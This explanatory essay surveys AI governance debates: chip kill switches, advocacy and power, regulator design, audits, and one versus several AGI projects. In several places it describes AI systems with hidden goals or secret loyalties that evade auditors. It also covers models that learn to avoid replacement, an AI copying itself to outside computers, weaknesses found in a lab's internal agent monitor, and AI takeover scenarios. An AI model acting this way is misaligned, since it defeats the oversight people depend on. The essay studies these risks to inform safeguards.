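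If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each issued a new digital signature every week. Because the same signatures would unlock every chip, a government could not easily exempt its own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. Any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all large-scale AI, but it could not halt only a rival's. The design therefore concentrates a great deal of power but makes it hard to use for anyone's particular advantage. Buterin regards both measures as temporary because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

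He has since applied the same ideas to corporate power and cyberattacks. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", in which he treats the state, corporations and civil society as forces that people need but should not allow to become too strong. To counter monopolies, he proposes letting outsiders build products that work with a dominant company's platform without its permission.

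iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately left advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. Vitalik Buterin supported this limit in October 2026 because the world needs time to repair old software. He thinks limiting what everyone can do with a model is much less harmful than limiting who may use it, and he fears a society in which people's credentials and nationality determine which models they can have.

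Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of this kind of limit. They count removing dangerous abilities from a model as a form of nonproliferation, and they argue that a model that cannot find software flaws is useless to the people trying to fix them. Also, if the limit covers only open models, the companies that keep their models private would still have the hacking skills, and the gap Howard describes between insiders and everyone else would remain.

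### Why attempts at control provoke resistance

Ngo is concerned more with the people who campaign for laws than with particular laws. In his 2024 post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argues that the AI safety community is more structurally power-seeking than most advocacy groups. He says it raises large sums, seeks influence inside governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and tries to prevent the release of research and model weights. He attributes this to its focus on results, its sense of urgency and its reliance on a small elite. He accepts that nobody can achieve much without seeking some power.

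Outsiders cannot check anyone's motives. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster and someone who wants to control AI for profit might both ask for the same licensing board. People therefore tend to judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, and Ngo thinks this habit is useful because people often use arguments to disguise ambition. He counts the open-source AI movement, hostile journalism and public criticism of billionaire donors among its results. Campaigners who believe they must ensure a good outcome may respond to each setback by seeking more control, which provokes more resistance. He advises them to inform the public and to work on mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated.

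Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and readers objected that his employer was seeking far more power than any advocacy group. He added a note granting that AI companies also strongly seek power, but arguing that the public already expected this and distrusted them accordingly. The objection does not refute his claim about campaigners, but it weakens any inference that less campaigning would mean less concentrated power, because the companies would keep expanding with fewer people trying to restrain them.

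Other readers argued that activists gain almost no power when they ask a government to regulate AI. Ngo replied that many proposals would let safety specialists decide which models to allow. Neither side measured how much power the AI safety movement had, and Ngo's comparison of it with other advocacy groups rests on his judgement.

The evidence that campaigners cause the resistance is also weak. A later review of the post argued that AI safety would have become partisan once it mattered in American elections, however cooperatively its supporters behaved. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189* (2026), reports a wave of personal attacks on people connected with AI safety. Most of the attacks targeted effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He considers them a deliberate attempt to stop public concern about AI from growing. The attacks are consistent with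 Ngo's prediction, but opponents might attack any movement that threatened their interests, whether or not it sought power.

### Whether spreading AI also spreads power

Howard, Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor all hope to prevent concentrated power partly by making AI more widely available. This could fail if attacking is much easier than defending. Suppose each group with a dangerous capability has a 0.1% chance of using it catastrophically in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* groups does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 groups and 63% for 1,000. A defence that stopped 99 of every 100 attacks would reduce the risk from 1,000 groups to about 1%.

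These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how good the defences would have to be. If the defences fell short, frightened people might accept the permanent protector that Buterin warns about. Spreading AI would then have concentrated power after all, and the supporters of a strong enforcer would have been right about the weapons.

Whether defence can keep up probably varies by field. In computer security, defenders can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and that defenders benefited because the tools were free. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026) reports Buterin's view that computer security naturally favours defence if developers use AI to prove mathematically that their programs are secure.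 He admits that a definition of "secure" can be more than a thousand lines long and still omit something. Old systems also take time to replace. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), reports that the American government and eight technology companies called for encryption methods to be changed rapidly after recent advances in cryptography. He thinks some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

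In biology, defenders cannot update people's bodies the way they update software. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on attackers still needing materials, equipment and practical skill. These requirements give governments something to control even when information is freely available, though such controls also need enforcing.

Cost is another obstacle to spreading power, because a published model is free to copy but expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to iProUP. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people would have to rent computers from a company that could cut them off. If AI systems do the work of employees, an organisation with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many AI workers, even when everyone has the same model.

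AI models are getting cheaper to run, but the strongest models may improve just as quickly. A university might be able to run today's best model in five years, but by then the leading companies might have a much better one. Howard's own account of how AI helps to build better AI suggests that the gap could grow. Publishing a model also does not guarantee variety. If thousands of organisations adopted the same open model, they would share its flaws, much like the customers of a single company, and nobody could make all of them install a fix.

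Wider access can still prevent some abuses. A newspaper, a court or a small country that can run a strong model can use it to check what a powerful company or government tells it, even if it could never match their computing power. This works only while its model is good enough to detect what the company's or government's stronger model is doing.

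## The case that good design can reduce both risks

Other researchers think the conflict between the two risks depends largely on how governments and companies design each measure. A safety law could put every advanced model under one agency, or it could make several competing companies pass the same test. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, consider both risks legitimate concerns and want institutions that address them together. They reject the choice between leaving AI to a few companies for safety's sake and releasing powerful models without enough oversight.

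Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that he thinks most of the measures he favours would help against both coups and misalignment. He thinks preventing one conflicts with preventing the other mainly over whether to merge AI development into a single project, and he would prefer several regulated projects to one.

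### Separating the regulator from the developer

Carlsmith's comparison with aviation authorities depends on separating the power to refuse a dangerous step from the power to use the technology. Suppose a company wants to train a model much more capable than its last one. It writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the step is acceptably safe, and sends it to officials who have no stake in any AI company and must keep the applicant's secrets. If they refuse, the company does more safety work before applying again. The company cannot proceed without the officials' approval, but they never control the model.

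Carlsmith would repeat this at each new level of capability instead of relying on one long pause. He would also let the standard change with circumstances. For example, if unapproved projects were catching up, the regulator might accept more risk from a careful developer, because further delay could let careless ones take the lead.

Carlsmith reads the policy writer Dean Ball as suggesting that restraint leads to centralisation, because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that drug companies and aircraft makers also have to experiment, yet nobody concludes from this that only one company should make drugs or aircraft.

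A regulator that can refuse approval still has power it could abuse. It could reject a sound safety case because the company's owner had criticised the president, or approve a weak one from a political ally. Carlsmith points out that governments already approve and forbid new technologies, so a domestic AI regulator would not be a new kind of authority. But its decisions could matter more than those of other regulators. An aircraft maker loses sales if approval takes an extra six months, whereas an AI developer might never catch up if a favoured rival automates its own research in that time.

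In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to limit this power. He proposes that a qualified outside body test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

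These limits make it harder for officials to punish a company on a pretext, but they leave out some of the dangers described in the coup report. None of the four tests checks whether a model secretly serves an executive, although a test for loss of control might happen to reveal it. If the rules applied only when a company released a model to customers, they would not cover a chief executive who kept the strongest model for private use. Carlsmith's approach would cover more of these cases, since the company would need approval before taking the next dangerous step in development.

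Separating the two roles is easier within one country because the government can already inspect companies and prosecute those that break the law. Countries have no such authority above them. Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk of misalignment, because it would need something close to a worldwide monopoly on force. Rival countries also risk having foreign reviewers take their secrets home.

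Two countries could avoid sharing secrets by stopping all dangerous AI development and approving nothing, but then they would have no agreed way to start again. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted checking might help. For example, an AI system could read one country's safety case and tell the other only whether it met the standard. Both countries would have to trust that system, however, which is difficult when the agreement exists to deal with AI systems that nobody can fully trust. He also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving it an expiry date. These arrangements could limit abuse of an international authority, but someone would still have to enforce its decisions.

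### Audits for hidden goals

A misaligned AI and a secretly loyal AI may both conceal their goals, so Forethought and 80,000 Hours recommend alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden goals. One model might have learned to avoid being replaced, and an executive might have trained another to keep him in charge. Both would behave well in ordinary tests. Auditors would look for situations in which the models behave differently, and for signs of the hidden goal inside each model.

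Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and a full record of changes to it. Someone who deliberately inserts a loyalty may leave traces there even if the finished model passes every test. In the experiment with secretly loyal models described earlier, auditors who could only question a model, without knowing whom it served, usually failed. Deeper access should help, but less with accidental misalignment, where there may be no suspicious change to find.

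An audit also gives the public little assurance if someone alters the model afterwards. Forethought therefore suggests calculating a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the model's weights and storing copies of it in several safe places. If anyone changed the weights, recalculating the fingerprint would give a different result. Several people would review all the code used in development, and different teams would control different stages. These precautions have to work against the company's most senior executives as well as outsiders. They would also make it harder for a misaligned AI researcher to tamper with the next model.

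Competing developers' systems can also monitor one another. Davidson suggests that a military robot could run on one company's AI while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. Someone who had corrupted only one of the systems could not rely on the robot in a coup. The arrangement also gives some protection against misalignment, but less if both companies use similar training methods and their systems develop the same fault.

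### Published rules and people who can report violations

Forethought wants developers to train their AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Developers would publish these rules in a model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave. If some details had to stay secret, trusted outsiders would get the full version. If the specification for a military robot did not settle how the robot should respond to an illegal order from the president, legislators could object before the army bought it. Published rules also help against misalignment, because testers can compare what a system does with what its developer intended.

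Rules that work in a constitutional crisis are hard to write. Forethought considers how an AI system should interpret an unclear law. If the system follows whatever the people who wrote the law privately meant, they gain power that nobody else can see in the text. If it obeys a court unconditionally, the judges could use it to seize power. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that it accepts. Forethought finds it more promising for the system to predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, but admits that this is not well defined.

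Laws can also be bad. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the American colonies broke British law when they declared independence. If California declared independence illegally, human soldiers would decide at the time whether to stop it, but an automated army would follow rules written in advance. Davidson agreed that strict obedience to the law might lock in too much, and thought societies should consider such cases before they automate their armed forces.

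Enforcing rules also requires people who will report violations. An engineer might learn that the chief executive had asked for a version of a model without safeguards, or that managers had ignored a test in which the model deceived them. A secure reporting channel and protection from dismissal would make the engineer more likely to come forward in either case. These measures become less effective as AI replaces employees, because fewer people see what is happening.

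Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But a system that can contact outsiders on its own initiative could do so by mistake, or use the channel to discredit someone trying to shut it down. Developers who want the protection would need to restrict what the system can send and to whom.

### Access for legislatures and other trusted bodies

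Forethought also wants several independent groups to know what the strongest AI can do and who is using it. These groups would include legislators from all the major parties, auditors and many of the developer's employees. For example, if usage records showed that a head of state's office had started using enormous amounts of computing power to plan an election campaign, an opposition legislator who saw them could raise the alarm.

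Davidson says people worried about misalignment look mainly for AI systems running without permission, whereas people worried about coups also have to examine authorised uses, because the person abusing the system may be in charge of it. Monitoring large uses of computing power could cover both problems if the records showed who started each job and why.

Some groups would also get to use the models. Forethought would decide this separately for each kind of capability:

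| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise employees, auditors, all major parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems at first, under close monitoring, and others later |
| Weapons development | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

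This would counter the danger of exclusive access, because auditors and a leader's opponents would have comparable tools. Amodei similarly proposes that any individual facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will steal or misuse a capability. Forethought proposes limiting this risk by sharing the most dangerous capabilities only with a small number of bodies that can check one another. Experts at those bodies may also be able to help with misalignment, since more people would have a chance to notice if a system was deceiving its developer.

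So far, these claims rest mostly on arguments about how each measure would work. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear how much of the problem the whole list of measures would solve. A powerful leader could remove many of the protections before trying to seize power. Forethought replies that no one person could remove all of them, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. It also thinks powerful people have a reason to agree on protections now, while none of them knows who will end up with the strongest AI.

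### Outside evaluators and audit laws in 2026

Developers have begun to let outsiders examine their systems more closely. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes a pilot study of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning the models produce as they work.

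On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies signed the White House accord on independent evaluation.

Anthropic kept its promise on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrow kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

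Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of review at which evaluators would see more and could publish without permission.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Asawa and Gonzalez object that developers also decide when evaluators get access and what they may study. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, which would remove some of that pressure.

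METR has nevertheless criticised the companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, after spending three weeks attacking it.

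These findings show that an evaluator can be critical even when the company chose it, but not that a company would tolerate a report that threatened its most valuable product. Because the findings concern misalignment and automated research, they also provide little evidence about whether an executive could secretly obtain a model without safeguards.

Six people can examine only a small part of Anthropic's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams with decades of practice behind them. Bank examiners also answer to a public authority, and a bank cannot replace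 them with examiners it prefers.

If the law required the evaluations, a company would find it harder to end them when they became inconvenient. Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315, as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. He says such laws should require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report serious incidents. Giving officials the power to block a model would go further.

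Under AB 1405, a California bill, auditors would enrol in a state registry and people could report misconduct by them. The registry could make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but it would not make auditors independent if developers still chose and paid them. A regulator could instead assign an auditor to each developer and fund the audits from a fee on all developers. Legislators would also have to decide who received the full report, since an audit would do little to prevent abuse by a chief executive if nobody else could read it.

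Asawa and Gonzalez propose going beyond audits by creating permanent research institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, that could study the most advanced AI without working for the companies. Legislators could then consult experts who had no product to sell. It would be difficult to keep these institutions independent if they needed the companies' money, computers and models for their research.

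### Whether safety rules favour large companies

Even a well-designed rule could concentrate power by driving small companies out. A developer with thousands of employees can assign fifty of them to prepare for an audit, while a company of twenty people cannot. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some evidence about this effect.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from suppliers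 that used personal data, as Google and Facebook gained a larger share of a smaller market.

By the end of 2018, total use of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. The study supports the fear that regulation can help the largest companies, but it also suggests that the early effects may be larger than the long-term ones.

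The numbers do not transfer directly to AI. The GDPR affected a market with many small suppliers, and a website could drop one by removing a few lines of code. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI, even without regulation. Legislators can also exempt smaller developers. Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their requirements to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether this protects them from higher costs.

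How the websites behaved may be more relevant than the size of the effect. They tended to stay with well-known suppliers when faced with legal uncertainty. A hospital buying an AI system might similarly choose a large developer that had passed an official audit over a startup that was exempt from one. A regulator could reduce this problem by offering small companies a cheap voluntary audit, which might even help them compete with better-known companies.

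The risk of a coup also depends on more than market share. A rule that raised the largest developer's share by a few percentage points could still reduce that risk if it stopped the developer's chief executive from secretly controlling its models, unless the rule left only one developer.

### When oversight strengthens officials

80,000 Hours warns that officials might also exploit their oversight of AI companies to gain power. For example, a president's appointees could run the agency that approves new models. They would learn through its inspections which company had the best system for political persuasion, and they could offer to approve that company's next model in return for a private version without safeguards.

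Leaving the companies alone would not remove this danger. Davidson notes that little now prevents the executive branch from demanding AI without safeguards, and that competing companies might find it hard to refuse. A law that forbade deals for such AI and let legislators inspect the government's use of AI could make it harder for officials to abuse the technology. Oversight is therefore more likely to help if it applies to the government as well as the companies.

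80,000 Hours mentions other ways attempts to prevent concentrated power could backfire. A detailed public account of how to stage a coup with AI might give someone the idea. People who expect their rivals to seize power might try to seize it first. 80,000 Hours recommends using less inflammatory language and concentrating on work that a would-be dictator could not easily exploit. For instance, a better method for finding hidden loyalties is less useful to a plotter than a list of weaknesses in the army's command system.

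Forethought also proposes dividing authority over AI between companies and governments. Contracts could let either side veto an especially dangerous project, and the legislature would build up its own technical expertise instead of relying on the executive branch. Amodei agrees that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very powerful AI. He also wants stronger checks inside companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies these rules would restrain, so his view of how much outside control is enough deserves some caution.

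Several overseers provide little protection if they all answer to the same person. A president whose party controlled the legislature and had appointed most of the judges could get every approval without anyone deciding independently. Giving opposition parties and allied governments access would help, but the allies might leak secrets, and a president could cut off the opposition's access by declaring an emergency.

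More vetoes can also make it harder to respond to misaligned AI. If an AI system began copying itself to outside computers, it would be dangerous to wait for a company, a regulator and a legislative committee to agree to shut it down. A better arrangement might require several bodies to approve a dangerous training run but allow any one of them to stop it. That would make reckless and secret projects harder to carry out. But it would also let a single hostile body halt a company for political reasons, so the company would need a quick appeal to a court that the body did not control.

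## Whether a single project would be safer

Davidson set out his reasons for preferring several projects to one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which he and Rose Hadshar published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They ask what would change if the United States merged its developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or shut down all but the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American, so China would remain a rival either way.

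They examine how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. Their tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say more firmly that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end most of the commercial race inside the United States. If two companies each expect the other to release a model next month, both have a reason to cut their safety tests short. A single project would have no such rival, although teams inside it might still compete.

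Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain would be as large as it looks, because a regulator could make both companies finish the same tests. Competition can also make AI safer, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research so that they look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. How much a merger would help therefore depends on how well the government would otherwise regulate the companies.

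A single American project could either intensify the race with China or ease it. A country that is far ahead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without losing its lead, so speeding up the American project might eventually reduce racing. Suppose three companies each own a third of America's AI chips. Together they could train a model with three times as much computing power as any of them has alone. If algorithms improve enough every eight months to halve the computing power a model needs, as Ho and colleagues estimated, tripling the computing power would be worth about 13 months of algorithm research. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the companies also need chips to serve their customers.

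China might respond by merging its own developers, which could cancel the gain. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the project too, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. Even if the American lead grew, leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Hadshar and Davidson therefore can't say whether a merger would make the international race better or worse.

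### Fewer independent centres of power

A merger would clearly concentrate power, but it is unclear by how much. It would remove rivals that could expose a hidden loyalty and give everyone else less access to advanced AI. Today, a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a competitor that sells a better one. A single project would have no such competitor, so it could sell an old model at a high price and keep the new one.

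One reader of the analysis doubted this economic account, noting that competition currently pushes prices close to the cost of running the models. A monopoly could charge more, so it would still have a good reason to sell something. But it wouldn't have to sell its strongest system, which matters most if the project's leaders want an advantage over everyone else.

A single project would also work more closely with the government. The president's staff have limited time to deal with AI companies, so if there were only one project, they could involve themselves in far more of its decisions. The project could draw on the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to check the other.

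Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to limit this. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could require it to disclose its capabilities and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. They think these protections would be weaker than real competition, because the government could reverse them. If the project stopped sharing its models during a crisis, its customers would have no other supplier. Competing companies would keep selling their models without being ordered to, because they need the revenue to survive.

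### Protecting the project's secrets

Merging developers would leave a spy fewer security systems to break into, and the government could concentrate its best protection on one organisation. Some readers thought the analysis understated this advantage. A spy needs to succeed at only one developer, and each additional developer employs more people who could leak secrets.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With these invented numbers, merging the developers into a single project would reduce the risk of theft if the project's chance of having a model stolen stayed below about 41%.

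A foreign government would want a merged project's model more than any one company's, perhaps much more, and might attack earlier, before the project had finished its defences. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to protect than all the separate companies combined. Instead of merging the companies, the government could provide strong security for several of them or require them to pay for it themselves.

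Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would make theft harder but give thieves a stronger motive. They think it is more likely to stop weaker groups than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying. Another reader objected that they should have compared the two arrangements at the same level of capability, not on the same date. If pooling chips speeds up development, the single project will have a dangerous model sooner and will have had less time to secure it.

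### The verdict and the replies

Hadshar and Davidson decide the question on power concentration because they expect the other benefits of a single project to be small. They think that regulation could control most of the domestic race and that a merger would probably intensify the race with China. They have also seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became powerful enough.

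They list several ways they could be wrong. Regulators might fail to control competing companies, or the government might be able to secure one project but not several. The first looked more plausible by December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that no new laws had followed eleven weeks after Amodei first publicly called for the industry to pace itself.

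Their estimate of the risk from misalignment also matters. They put it below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many other people's estimates, and they have not modelled how this risk trades off against power concentration. One reader thought their whole conclusion depended on this estimate. If a merger removed a fifth of the risk of an AI takeover, it would lower a 10% risk by two percentage points and a 50% risk by ten. Someone who starts from 50% could accept a much larger risk of dictatorship in return.

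Another reader argued that every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned AI. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance of at least one escape would be about 23%. But developers use similar methods and may make the same mistake. If their failures always coincided, the chance of at least one escape would remain 5%. A single project would also train many models, so merging would not reduce the number of chances to one. The argument is strongest if one escaped AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, and weaker if other developers' systems could help contain it.

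Others thought merging would greatly slow the development of more capable AI, which would give safety researchers more time. One reader cited nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after one faction won most of the government funding for a reactor design called the tokamak. Another replied that fusion had lacked good enough magnets and materials, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. Poor management could slow an AI project too, even if it had more chips than any company. But a merger that slowed American AI would also be much less useful for staying ahead of China.

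A more detailed proposal would restrict what the single project may do. The project would carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would also test whether the model could cause a catastrophe. More than five private companies would then adapt the model, build products with it and sell access. Hadshar and Davidson like this kind of design, which would preserve competition among the companies that sell to customers.

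However, the project would still have the model first, and under this proposal it could develop AI agents to help with its research. Its leaders could use those agents to build a stronger model before the companies received the previous one. They could also put a hidden loyalty into the original model, and every company's product might inherit it. The design therefore does more to protect customers from high prices than to protect a country from the project's leaders.

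The quality of the government matters under either arrangement. One reader started to draft a similar analysis but gave up because they expected the Trump administration to choose a leader who did not understand the dangers. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad single project is larger than the average difference between one project and several. They also note that both arrangements need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. A government that could be trusted with a merger might therefore be able to regulate the companies well enough without one.

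### How long a lead lasts without a merger

The harm from merging depends on how concentrated AI would become anyway. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

This is good evidence that no developer could keep the best published model for long. But a few companies can take turns in the lead while everyone else remains far behind. The index also can't measure models that developers keep to themselves, so it will be a worse guide to who is ahead if they withhold their best ones. According to Ya Libnan, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their company's strongest internal models were no longer safe to release.

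Automated AI research could end the pattern. Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead when its AI becomes able to do most of its research, which makes its progress ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 70 weeks at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too, so it stays seven weeks behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. The leader might use those weeks to break into its rival's computers or to win contracts that pay for far more chips. It might also stop publishing models that competitors could learn from.

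Hadshar and Davidson worry that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, which would centralise AI without a merger. They think good rules could make this very unlikely. For example, the government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. The leader would still be very powerful, and selling weights to more companies would give thieves more places to steal them from.

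Another way to limit the leader is to delay its use of each new model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, Ya Libnan reports. That wait is longer than the median lead on Epoch's index. A company that paused alone would usually expect a competitor to overtake it, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that covers every developer. If all developers had to wait, the pause could also give those just behind the leader time to catch up.

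Rising training costs alone probably wouldn't leave only one developer. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. The number of developers may fall as costs rise, but three developers could still check one another, which they couldn't do if they merged.

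### Sharing control between countries

An international project would try to keep the advantages of merging without giving one country full control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea in papers and notes, most of them from a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue. Its main model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought prefers this comparison to the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses.

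Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project whose founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them.

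The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions would include when to release a model, which company should build it and what limits to put on its goals, such as a ban on loyalty to any single person or country. According to the plan's summary, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty does not include this requirement.

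The omission could matter a great deal. The draft divides ownership of the project like this:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would be enough to take every major decision alone if those decisions did not also require the separate approval of six founding members.

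The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so no country could use a stored copy alone. But the project has to combine the parts to run the model, so this protects stored copies better than running ones. An American government that wanted to seize the project would probably try to take the running systems and disable the switches. Forethought suggests that the US government might find the switches unacceptable, and offers a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

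The United States would give up some control in return for money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a competing project, much as European countries founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought admits many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to become overwhelmingly powerful.

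The need to share control is clearest if the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this might happen. The first project to build AGI would decide what goals to give it and who may change them. If AI research accelerated fast enough, the project would soon have superintelligence while other countries did not. The project might then automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. It could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

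A private company is the least likely to become too powerful for outsiders to stop, because its government can monitor it and take control by force. No higher authority at home could do this to a government project, though other countries could threaten war or cut off its chip supplies. Those measures would be harder to use against an international project whose members included the countries that make the chips. Such a project might be the hardest to stop from outside, and would depend heavily on its members restraining one another.

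Forethought nevertheless thinks the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, whereas a company's chief executive might ignore the board. The coalition would fix each country's share of the votes in advance, so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, for example with digital citizens. The arrangement would also be temporary, since the draft treaty would require members to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

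Forethought would not give every country an equal say, because it expects the United States to reject this and worries about support for authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the surveyed countries most likely to join the project, 31% did. The survey did not ask about AI. The plan would leave most of humanity with little say in the decisions. Non-members would get a share of the profits and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty, but they might doubt that promise once they could no longer enforce it.

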